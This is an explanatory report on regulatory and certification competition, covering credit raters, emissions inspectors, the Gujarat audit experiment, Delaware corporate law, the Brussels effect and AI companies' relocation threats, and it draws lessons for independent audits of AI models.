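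A user's benefit is *a* + *b* + *c*, where *a* is the part of the product's value that everyone knows, *b* is its hidden quality and *c* is any concession from the sponsor, such as a cheaper licence. If the sponsor's profit is *π*, the certifier endorses the product when

*a* + *b* + *c* + *απ* ≥ 0.

Users adopt an endorsed product if they expect to gain from it, or at least not lose, on average.

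Suppose adoption is worth 10 to the sponsor, there are no concessions, and *b* is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 10. A strong product has an *a* of −2 and a weak one has an *a* of −8, so users would reject both without an endorsement. A friendly certifier has an *α* of 0.8 and a strict one has an *α* of 0.2. The friendly certifier endorses the strong product when −2 + *b* + 8 is at least 0, so when *b* is at least −6.

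| Product | Certifier | Chance of endorsement | Users' average gain if endorsed | Sponsor's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Friendly | 80% | 0 | 8 |
| Strong | Strict | 50% | 3 | 5 |
| Weak | Friendly | 50% | −3 | 0 |
| Weak | Strict | 20% | 0 | 2 |

The friendly certifier endorses the weak product half the time, but users know that its endorsement means little and don't buy the product. The weak product's sponsor does better with the strict certifier, even though the product will probably fail certification. Users need only a little reassurance about the strong product, so its sponsor would lose sales by going to the strict certifier.

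A weak product can also win users with concessions. If users gain exactly what the sponsor loses from a price cut, the sponsors of weak and strong products both do best with a certifier that gives users' and sponsors' interests equal weight. The weak product's sponsor then cuts its price by 4 and expects a profit of 3.6, while the strong product's sponsor cuts its price by 1 and expects 8.1.

Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, looked for this pattern in nearly 60 standards bodies, mostly in computing and telecommunications. They scored each body's friendliness to sponsors from 0 to 4, with one point each for being a special interest group, having only companies as members, deciding by simple majority and being younger than most of the others. They also scored the concessions each body demanded, such as free patent licences and binding settlement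 of disputes.

The correlation between the two scores was −0.53, so friendlier bodies tended to demand less. Bodies that required free licences averaged 0.6 for friendliness, compared with 1.6 for the rest. The correlation was stronger in fields with many rival bodies, where sponsors had more choice. Bodies in mature fields, whose standards are probably more attractive to users, averaged 1.7 for friendliness, compared with 1.1 elsewhere, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The scores are crude, and the study compared the bodies' rules but did not observe how sponsors chose among them.

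In this model, letting sponsors choose their certifiers does little harm, because users recognize a lenient certifier and are themselves harmed if the product is bad. If the flaw harms only other people, users have no reason to check the certifier, as in Alalawi and colleagues' game, and the sponsor can pick the most lenient one without losing users. The same may happen when buyers want a certificate mainly because the law requires one.

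### Credit ratings after Fitch grew

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to default on its debt. Borrowers have paid for most ratings since the early 1970s, when cheap photocopying made it hard to sell ratings to investors. The rules for many pension funds and insurers depend on ratings, so a higher rating makes a bond easier to sell.

Moody's and Standard & Poor's dominated credit rating until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares the two older agencies' ratings across industries and years from 1995 to 2006.

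Becker and Milbourn found that where Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points, a typical variation in their data, the older agencies' ratings rose by about as much as if one company in five had moved up a step. The figure was one in nine after they allowed for lasting differences between companies and for changes in the companies' finances. Ratings also predicted bond prices and defaults less well as Fitch's share grew. Companies with poor ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those with good ones when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

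Companies shopping for the best rating probably did not cause this, because Moody's and S&P rated almost every corporate bond sold publicly in the US, whether or not the issuer paid. Becker and Milbourn think competition instead reduced the future profits from a good reputation, so the agencies had less reason to protect theirs. Abadi and Brunnermeier's blockchain record-keepers had the same problem once competition removed their profits.

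Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the question in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved industry differences that might affect both. The rise in corporate ratings may therefore have had other causes.

According to *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, S&P's and Moody's ratings of government debt were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to raise ratings to win business.

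### Emissions tests that drivers want to pass

Drivers who need an emissions certificate gain little from an honest test, because most of the pollution harms other people. Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts* that 27 American states leave testing to competing private firms and 11 run the test sites themselves. When one state tightened its limits, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately, which suggests that inspectors were adjusting the results.

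*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites in New York State. Test sites with more competitors passed a larger share of cars, and they were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. But each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance of passing only slightly, by less than 0.1 percentage points from a base of 93 per cent.

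Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, argue that New York already had so many test sites that one more hardly mattered. In Chile, the government decides how many firms may inspect vehicles in each area and sets the price through tenders. About half the areas had only one firm. Barahona and colleagues compared results before and after a new firm arrived, using more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old.

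A new competitor made cars nearly 10 percentage points more likely to pass inspection at existing firms. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose by about 5 points from 90 per cent, so stations failed about half as many cars as before. Pass rates began rising at least six months before the new firm opened, probably because existing firms wanted a reputation for easy passes by the time customers had a choice. The effect was largest when a single firm gained its first rival, and further competitors added little.

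Pollution monitors in areas with a new firm recorded about 20 per cent more fine particles. The government usually added firms where the number of cars was growing, which may explain part of the rise. Barahona and colleagues found no increase in accidents, even though stations also became more lenient in safety inspections, possibly because drivers learn about a fault even when their car passes and have good reason to get their own brakes repaired.

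Barahona and colleagues recommend having firms compete for an exclusive contract in each area. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31 per cent higher than they would be under that system. Alternatively, the government could assign drivers to stations and charge those who want to switch.

### Banks and their supervisors

An American bank operates under a charter from either its state or the federal government. State-chartered banks have both a state and a federal supervisor, and the two take turns examining many of these banks on a fixed schedule. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2012) uses this rotation to compare state and federal supervisors on the same banks under the same rules. A bank could not time its examinations to get the more lenient supervisor, so the difference in leniency cannot come from banks choosing whom to face.

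Agarwal and colleagues studied banks with less than $10 billion in assets from 1996 to 2010, which were examined every 12 or 18 months, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. Federal supervisors downgraded banks' safety ratings about twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits under federal supervisors. Banks failed more often in states with more lenient supervisors.

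In a 2013 version of their study, Agarwal and colleagues attribute state supervisors' leniency to greater concern for the local economy and to differences in staff and money. They found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the hope of later jobs in banking. Supervisors can therefore be lenient without depending on a particular bank's fees, and taking away a bank's choice of examiner would not by itself make all supervisors equally strict.

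Banks can still choose between supervisors by changing their charter. In March 2007 Countrywide, a very large mortgage lender, gave up its national bank charter and moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that was funded by fees from the institutions it supervised and had a reputation for lenient supervision. Countrywide was in serious trouble by January 2008, when Bank of America agreed to buy it. Washington Mutual, another lender, supplied more than a tenth of the agency's revenue and failed that September.

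Countrywide had made most of its bad loans before it switched supervisors, so the new supervisor did not cause most of the losses. The case is better evidence that a bank could leave a supervisor it found too demanding. In 2010 Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision and made it harder for banks facing serious enforcement action to change charter.

### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollution and sent a report to the state regulator. The scheme had several safeguards on paper. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban auditors who filed false reports.

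Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half of the factories at random for the new system and left the others with the old one for comparison. The experiment ran through 2009 and 2010 and made four changes:

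- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool, enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings at the same factories, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
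- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, factories paid auditors about 24,000 rupees on average, although a full audit cost up to about 40,000 to carry out. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements. Auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for soot and other particles from their boilers, but repeat checks found that only 41 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the reported readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of auditors' readings falsely showed that a factory had met the limit.

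Auditors under the new system were about 80 per cent less likely to file such false reports. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come merely from better auditors joining the experiment.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in factories under the new system (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary). The estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if a few extremely high readings are given less weight. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for factories far above the limits.

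Because the factories received all the main changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. There is some evidence that pay for accuracy had its own effect, since reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the other changes support one another. If factories still chose their auditors, one known for leniency would keep getting work despite occasional checks. Without checks, auditors could pocket a higher fee, and a fixed fee would leave room for bribes.

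The results suggest that a reform should stop the company from choosing its auditor or controlling the auditor's pay, and should have someone else repeat some of the auditor's work. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at about $7,300. The study lasted two years, which is too short to tell whether the people repeating the checks would eventually collude with the auditors.

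### Where reputation kept certifiers honest

Becker and Milbourn cite several cases in which competition or reputation had better effects. Ratings of insurance companies became more informative when S&P began to compete with A.M. Best, previously the only agency rating them. A study of Moody's and S&P from 1997 to 2002 found that the agencies' concern for reputation outweighed their conflict of interest.

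Competition also improved the work of stock analysts, who forecast companies' results. Investors who use the forecasts pay for them indirectly, and everyone can see within months whether a forecast was right. The buyer of a bond rating may wait ten or twenty years to learn whether it was right.

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Most factories wanted a cheap pass, but a few may have valued a report that the regulator would believe. This incentive was not enough to keep auditors honest in ordinary audits.

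### What this implies for AI audits

An auditor that a developer hires and pays faces a similar conflict of interest. Suppose it finds a dangerous flaw in a model. Reporting the flaw carries a 50 per cent chance of losing a client worth $5 million in future profit, an expected cost of $2.5 million. Keeping quiet carries a 5 per cent chance of being found out and losing its whole business, worth $30 million, an expected cost of $1.5 million. An auditor that cared only about money would therefore keep quiet.

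If repeat tests raised the chance of discovery to 20 per cent, the expected cost of silence would rise to $6 million, and the auditor would report the flaw. But if competition had cut the value of its business to $10 million, the expected cost would be only $2 million, and the tests would no longer be enough to make it report. If a regulator assigned the auditor and paid its fee, the auditor would lose nothing by reporting the flaw, so even a small risk of discovery would give it a reason to do so.

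Customers may insist on strict audits of a diagnostic tool, but they have little reason to demand them for the risk that a model helps a stranger make a biological weapon. For that risk, some AI companies' proposals would remove one of the main protections in the Gujarat experiment by letting developers choose their auditors.

Repeat checks are harder for AI than for a factory chimney. A second team may find a flaw only because it had more skill or time, so its result doesn't prove that the first team was dishonest. Checks would work better on narrow questions, such as whether the auditor ran the tests it described and reported the results accurately. The second team would also need the same version of the model as the first. In Gujarat, auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could run its filters that day. A developer could similarly give auditors a more cautious model than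 the one it sells.

Random assignment needs a pool of qualified auditors with no stake in the developer, and few may exist for frontier models. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. For complicated audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor for several years. A regulator could follow the Chilean proposal and hire a single auditor for each type of risk by tender. That auditor's mistakes would then affect every model, unless a second assigned auditor also had to approve each model.

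Honest reports reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could punish the factories they exposed. The regulator had cut off power or water to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. If an AI law required independent audits but gave nobody the power to act on bad findings, the reports might be accurate while the models remained just as dangerous.

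## Moving to another jurisdiction: do governments lower their rules?

American company law provides the longest record of how governments behave when the companies they govern can leave. A company can move its charter to another state by filing papers and, in most cases, winning a shareholder vote, without moving an office or an employee. Cary expected this freedom to make states favour managers, while Winter expected falling share prices to hurt any state that did. Researchers have been testing both predictions since the 1980s.

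### What a Delaware charter is worth

If competition between states for company charters serves shareholders, companies incorporated in Delaware, which won that competition, should be worth more than others. Daines (2001), in *Does Delaware Law Improve Firm Value?*, compared companies by Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. Delaware companies had a significantly higher Q than similar companies incorporated elsewhere and were more likely to receive takeover bids.

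Later work found much less evidence that incorporating in Delaware raises a company's value. Subramanian (2004), in *The Disappearing Delaware Effect*, found a premium only among small companies, and only from 1991 to 1996. Larger companies, which made up 98 per cent of his sample by size, had no premium in any year from 1991 to 2002. *Does Delaware Incorporation Affect Firm Value?* (2015) found signs of a loss, because investors demanded a higher return from companies incorporated outside their home state, including in Delaware.

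Bebchuk, Cohen and Ferrell (2002), in *Does the Evidence Favor State Competition in Corporate Law?*, argue that even a lasting premium in the value of Delaware companies would prove little. Companies choose their state, and those that choose Delaware may have been more valuable to begin with. Delaware also has a well-developed legal system that lawyers everywhere know, which makes its charter useful even if its rules favour managers. Suppose that competition leads every state to protect managers too much, cutting the value of a $100 share to $95, and that Delaware's courts add back $2. Comparing Delaware with other states would show the $2 premium but not the $5 loss.

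Nevada's experience is a problem for critics of competition between jurisdictions. In 2001 the state freed directors and officers from much of their personal liability, but Eldar (2017), in *Can Lax Corporate Law Increase Shareholder Value?*, found no convincing evidence that a Nevada charter lowers share prices. However, the companies that would lose most from such a law can incorporate elsewhere, so we can learn little from this about how it would affect companies without a Nevada charter.

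### What attracts companies

Bebchuk and Cohen (2003), in *Firms’ Decisions Where to Incorporate*, examined what companies look for when they choose a state, using data on 6,530 listed companies at the end of 1999. Delaware had chartered 58 per cent of them, and most of the others were incorporated in the state where they had their headquarters. Indiana kept 70 per cent of the companies headquartered there and Minnesota 75 per cent, while California kept 22 per cent and Illinois 11 per cent.

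Antitakeover statutes, which make it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes, explain part of the difference. Bebchuk and Cohen estimate that states with all the standard statutes kept 49 per cent of their local companies and would have kept only 23 per cent without them. Massachusetts, Ohio and Pennsylvania passed unusually harsh versions that even supporters of state competition condemned, and there is no evidence that they lost any charters as a result. Winter expected buyers to replace bad managers, but these statutes keep such buyers out.

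The estimate compares states at a single point in time, so it may overstate the effect. A legislature sometimes passes such a statute because a large local employer asks for it, and that employer might have stayed anyway. Even so, the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that states win companies mainly by protecting shareholders.

### Tesla, Texas and Delaware's new law

In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion. Musk moved Tesla's charter to Texas that June and urged other companies to follow. In March 2025 Delaware passed SB 21, which rewrote part of its company law. Lawyers from firms representing Meta, Musk and Tesla had attended meetings about the law in February (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026).

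Under the old rule, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder avoided the courts' strictest review only if a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. Now either approval is enough, except when the controlling shareholder is buying the others out. Under the new law, nobody with less than a third of the votes counts as a controlling shareholder, and shareholders have a more limited right to inspect company records.

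Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, measured how share prices reacted when legislators announced the bill. They found that the 1,000 largest Delaware companies lost 1.4 per cent, or about $700 billion, relative to the 1,000 largest companies from other states. Companies whose founders or insiders hold shares with extra votes fell by a further 2.3 per cent relative to other Delaware companies. Share prices had hardly moved a few months earlier when Delaware's Supreme Court reaffirmed the stricter rule, which suggests that investors had been content with it.

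*Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (2025) found no discernible effect on shareholder value. The results of such studies depend on which days and companies they cover. Many companies with extra-vote shares are technology companies, whose share prices were falling for other reasons in late February 2025, though Khoo and Tallarita controlled for size, profits and debt. The evidence leans towards a loss for shareholders, but its size is uncertain.

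Delaware's legislators were responding to the fear of an exodus that had not happened. According to Spotlight Delaware (2026), charters and related fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue. But no company pays more than $250,000 a year, so a single departure costs the state very little. Analysis Group's *DExit Trends* counted 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and 1 July 2026, and five that moved in. Even if all 33 had paid the maximum, Delaware would have lost about $8 million a year, or 0.4 per cent of its income from charters.

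Insurance Journal's *Delaware High Court Upholds Elon Musk-Led Overhaul of State’s Business Law* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for the governor's office, who said that Musk "left and attempted to take everyone else with him" and that the law made companies stay. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the law, but critics also predicted an exodus in 2015, when Delaware banned company bylaws that made shareholders who sued and lost pay the company's legal costs. *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21* found that the exodus never came, and that companies stopped adopting such bylaws even in states that still allowed them. A dominant state may therefore be able to keep its rules with less risk of losing companies than its officials expect.

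The concession didn't stop the departures either. Twelve of the 33 companies, including the computer maker Dell, left in the first half of 2026, more than nine months after SB 21 took effect. Six of the twelve had a shareholder with more than a third of the votes, the kind of owner SB 21 was supposed to satisfy. Texas and Nevada had meanwhile changed their own laws. Texas now lets companies require shareholders to own a minimum stake before they can sue on the company's behalf or put a proposal to a vote.

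Shareholders can block some of these moves. In *The State of US Reincorporations*, Nolledo, Wenger and Wendt report four failed votes in the second half of 2025, all on moves to Nevada. In June 2026 the aircraft company Archer Aviation won only 31 per cent support for a move to Texas. However, *Reincorporations* (2026) cites an analysis showing that BlackRock, one of the largest investors in American companies, backed almost every company that sought to move to Texas. Where one person controls most of the votes, the other shareholders cannot vote a move down. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase moved to Texas with its controlling shareholder's written consent, without a shareholder meeting.

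Delaware still chartered 87 per cent of the companies that went public in the first half of 2026, up from 77 per cent in 2025. By value its share was only 7 per cent, because SpaceX, worth $1.77 trillion, chose Texas. On the whole, Delaware weakened its protection of small shareholders because it feared losing companies, as Cary predicted. But it changed only one part of its law, after a century of dominance, and the shareholders it may have harmed can sell their shares.

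### Inspecting the ship in port

Owners can change a ship's legal home almost as easily as a company can change its own. The law of the country where a ship is registered governs its safety and crew, and owners can choose a country they have no other connection with. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40 per cent of the world's shipping by tonnage. In 1978 the Liberian-registered tanker Amoco Cadiz broke up off Brittany and spilled over 200,000 tonnes of oil, polluting a coast whose residents had no say in Liberian law.

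Fourteen European maritime authorities responded with the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control, which took effect in July 1982. Each authority agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships that called at its ports, and to detain dangerous ones until the owner repaired them. Inspectors apply the international conventions to every ship, even if the country where it is registered never ratified them, so owners can't avoid the rules in these ports by registering ships in such a country. The members also share their results, so inspectors in Le Havre can see that a ship failed in Rotterdam.

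The members later began to publish a ranking of countries by how often inspectors detain their ships, and to inspect ships from badly ranked countries more often. Delays are expensive, so owners have a reason to prefer a better-ranked registry and registries have a reason to improve. Liberia and the Marshall Islands are now on the list of best performers. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre described the result as a race to the middle, in which the worst registries improved but still require less of ships than the traditional maritime countries do.

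Shipowners can avoid port inspection by trading only with countries that don't inspect, as the owners of many old tankers carrying sanctioned oil do. Inspectors can also spot a cracked hull more easily than they can find out what the crew did at sea last month. Similarly, a government that tests AI models before they go on sale could examine the finished model but would know little about an accident during training in another country.

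### Control of a large market

In *Trading Up* (1995), the political scientist David Vogel described another way strict rules can spread. Federal law let California keep stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and later let other states copy them. Carmakers would not give up the country's largest state market, and once they had learned to build cleaner cars, they had less reason to resist the same limits elsewhere. Congress raised the national standard to roughly California's level in 1990. Vogel called this the California effect. German carmakers similarly backed stricter European limits in the 1980s, partly because they already built cleaner cars for America.

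The legal scholar Anu Bradford extended the idea to the European Union in a 2012 article and in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). Companies often follow EU rules worldwide without any treaty, and other governments then sometimes copy the rules, as many did with the EU's data protection law. Bradford argues that this happens only under five conditions:

- The market is so large that companies won't give it up.
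- The government has the expertise and powers to write detailed rules and punish those who break them.
- It prefers stricter rules than other governments do, since a company that obeys the strictest rule usually satisfies the others as well.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move, such as sales to consumers. Investment capital can go elsewhere.
- Companies find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make different versions for different markets.

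The last condition matters most for AI, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a rule costs a company *F* once, for testing, and *v* for each user every year, perhaps because a safety filter makes the product less attractive. The company has *N* users outside the strict market, and a separate version for them would cost *K* a year. It follows the rule everywhere if

*vN* < *K*.

The cost of the tests, *F*, doesn't affect this choice, because the company has to pay it to sell in the strict market at all. Suppose there are 400 million users outside the strict market (*N*), a second version costs $60 million (*K*), and the filter costs 10 cents a user. Including the filter for users outside the strict market would cost $40 million, which is less than the cost of a second version, so everyone gets the filter. At 50 cents a user, it would cost $200 million, so the company makes two versions.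 The company leaves the strict market only if complying there costs more in total than it earns there.

By this reasoning, tests and published reports required in one large market should benefit people elsewhere, because the company pays for them once. Restrictions on what a chatbot may do for its users are more likely to apply only where the law requires them, since a developer can switch them on or off by location.

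A higher authority can also end the California effect. In June 2025 Congress and President Trump revoked the federal permission behind several of California's newer vehicle rules, including one to phase out sales of new petrol cars, and California sued. Carmakers had followed the state's rules because they couldn't give up sales there, but this gave the state no power over the federal government.

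### A minimum tax and its exception

Company profits are much easier to move than car buyers. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 per cent for corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million. If a subsidiary pays only 5 per cent on €100 million of profit in a tax haven, the parent company's country can collect the remaining €10 million. The haven then gains little by keeping its tax low, because the company pays 15 per cent anyway. Several havens have introduced a 15 per cent tax of their own to collect the difference themselves.

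The United States objected to other countries taxing its companies in this way, and in 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax. That June, the other members of the G7, a group of rich countries, agreed to exempt companies with American parents from the top-up taxes that countries charge on profits earned outside their borders. The wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026. These companies still pay the American minimum tax and any top-up tax that a host country charges on profits made there. The rules were designed to catch small havens, and the United States was powerful enough to win an exemption by threatening to retaliate.

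### What an AI company can move

United Nations University expects developers to shift work away from countries with strict rules, but its article gives no example of a company that has done so. Whether moving would help a developer depends on which activity the rule covers.

| Activity | What a move involves | Rules the company still faces |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | A filing and usually a shareholder vote | Almost everything except company law |
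| Training a model | Chips, electricity and data centres elsewhere | Rules on selling the finished model |
| Headquarters and staff | Persuading people to relocate | Rules on sales and on assets left behind |
| Sales to a market's residents | Impossible, because the customers stay | None on sales there, if it stops selling |

Training is the safety-relevant activity that developers can most easily move abroad, because they already rent data centres in many countries and can send a model's weights across a border in hours. In a British copyright case, Getty Images sued Stability AI for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of its claim during the 2025 trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Stability had not moved to avoid the law, but the British rule on training applied only within the country's borders.

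The EU's AI Act applies to AI sold in the EU, wherever the company is based. It also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting EU copyright law. According to the Act's preamble, this requirement applies wherever they trained the model.

### Talk of leaving California

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models, and warned that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He noted in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but his stated objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost instead of by how people used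 them.

A year later he signed SB 53, which left out the earlier bill's requirements for a shutdown capability and outside audits. The warning that companies would leave may have contributed to the weaker law, but so did objections from academics and members of Congress who had no company to relocate.

In September 2025, shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, OpenAI was trying to restructure so that investors could own shares in its for-profit business. Its parent was a non-profit, so the attorneys general of California and Delaware had to decide whether to object. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that $19 billion of funding was at risk if the plan failed. SFist's *OpenAI Rumored to Be Considering Move Out of California* (2025) cited the Journal's unnamed sources, who called relocation a "last-ditch" option. OpenAI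 said that it had no concrete plans to move.

Moving OpenAI's headquarters out of California would not have ended the authority of either the Delaware or the California attorney general. Its non-profit was already chartered in Delaware, and California's authority covers out-of-state non-profits that do business or hold assets there. But California could have lost jobs and taxes. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, records that OpenAI generates thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year for the state's economy.

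In its agreement with the attorney general, OpenAI promised to keep its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties, and to give 21 days' notice before moving. It also agreed that a committee of the non-profit's board can stop a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it, and that the for-profit's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, on safety questions. In return, the attorney general agreed not to object.

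The next day, the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) announced its own decision not to object, after a review of more than a year. It noted that OpenAI had first proposed to remove the non-profit from control of the business and had dropped that plan after both attorneys general intervened. OpenAI made that concession in May, months before the reports that it might leave, so the threat did not prevent it.

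Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path* relays a later Wall Street Journal report that Altman personally assured the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would stay and expand. The promise seems to have had some value in the negotiations, but it is impossible to tell whether Bonta would otherwise have asked for more. Critics quoted in Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) thought the safeguards left important questions open. OpenAI threatened to leave, or let others think it might, and then offered to stay. It never moved, and California got new conditions.

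### Refusing a code and withholding products

Altman had made a more public threat against Europe in May 2023, when he said that OpenAI would try to comply with the draft AI Act but would "cease operating" there if it couldn't. He withdrew the remark within days. The final Act imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models that were not in the Commission's original draft. OpenAI also lobbied officials in private. *Time* reported that some of the changes the company wanted appeared in the text Parliament approved in June 2023, so this lobbying probably achieved more than the threat.

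In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help developers meet those duties. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said some measures "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*. xAI, Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to TechInformed, xAI criticised the rest as "overreach", and no Chinese company was on the first list of signatories.

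Meta and xAI remained subject to the AI Act after refusing to sign all or part of the EU code of practice. Meta still had to comply with the Act's duties from 2 August 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and xAI has to show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. Signing the code is only the easiest way to prove compliance, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected signatories to face lighter scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission confirmed the code without rewriting it to win Meta over, and it still lists xAI under the safety chapter alone and leaves Meta out.

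Meta's finances help to explain why it refused the code but kept selling in Europe, which supplied about $38 billion of its $165 billion in revenue in 2024. The Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models, or about $5 billion for Meta that year. Meta therefore had good reason to dispute its duties under the Act but little reason to leave the European market.

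The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the rules faced their first test by mid-October, over incidents at AI laboratories. How the Commission handles this test will affect whether the EU meets Bradford's second condition, since a large market has little influence if its government doesn't enforce its rules.

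Some companies have partly exited Europe by withholding products. In 2024 Meta's licence for the image-reading versions of its Llama 3.2 models excluded people and companies based in the EU, and Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. Apple withheld its Apple Intelligence features from the EU that year and released them there in 2025. Their complaints were mainly about data protection and competition law, not the AI Act. In September 2025 Apple asked the EU to repeal the competition law, the Digital Markets Act, but the Commission refused.

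OpenAI gave way to Italy's data protection authority in 2023. In March the authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data and a check on users' ages, which met most of the authority's demands.

### Lobbying instead of leaving

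The EU did delay other parts of the AI Act. Duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, and in 2026 lawmakers agreed to delay most of them until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, until August 2028.

More than 40 large European companies, including Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML, had petitioned in July 2025 for a two-year pause. They argued that the rules were unclear and that Europe was falling behind, but they did not threaten to move. The US government was also pressing the EU to loosen its technology rules at the time. Another reason for the delay was practical, as European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The delay is therefore better evidence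 of the power of voice, and of fear about competitiveness, than of any company's exit.

New York's RAISE Act went through a similar process. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million and bring the text closer to California's. Investors and technology executives had spent heavily against it, and a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first election target.

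A developer would have gained little by leaving either state, because both laws apply based on the size of the developer and its models, not the location of its headquarters. OpenAI signed its agreement to stay in California four weeks after Newsom signed SB 53. Illinois's later law restored the outside audits that California had dropped. The three laws are weaker than the first bills in California and New York, but the states have not undercut one another since.

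The companies' other option was to ask Washington to override the states. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the House's proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. An attempt to put a ban in the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, and Congress had not passed an override by early August 2026.

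Supporters of a federal override argue that fifty sets of rules would burden small developers most, which is a fair objection if the rules conflict. But California, New York and Illinois have similar requirements, and the largest developers already publish much of what the laws require. If the federal government overrode state laws without replacing them, every developer would get the lax rules it might otherwise have moved to find, without paying to move or losing customers. Large markets help states resist companies that threaten to leave, but they don't protect states from a federal override.

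### A company that did move

Manus is the clearest case of an AI company that changed countries. Its developers launched an AI agent from China in March 2025, then moved the headquarters to Singapore and cut most of their Chinese staff. They seem to have moved more for access to foreign investors, customers and American AI models than for lighter safety rules. Manus ran partly on Claude, which Anthropic does not offer in China. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy the company for a reported $2 billion or more.

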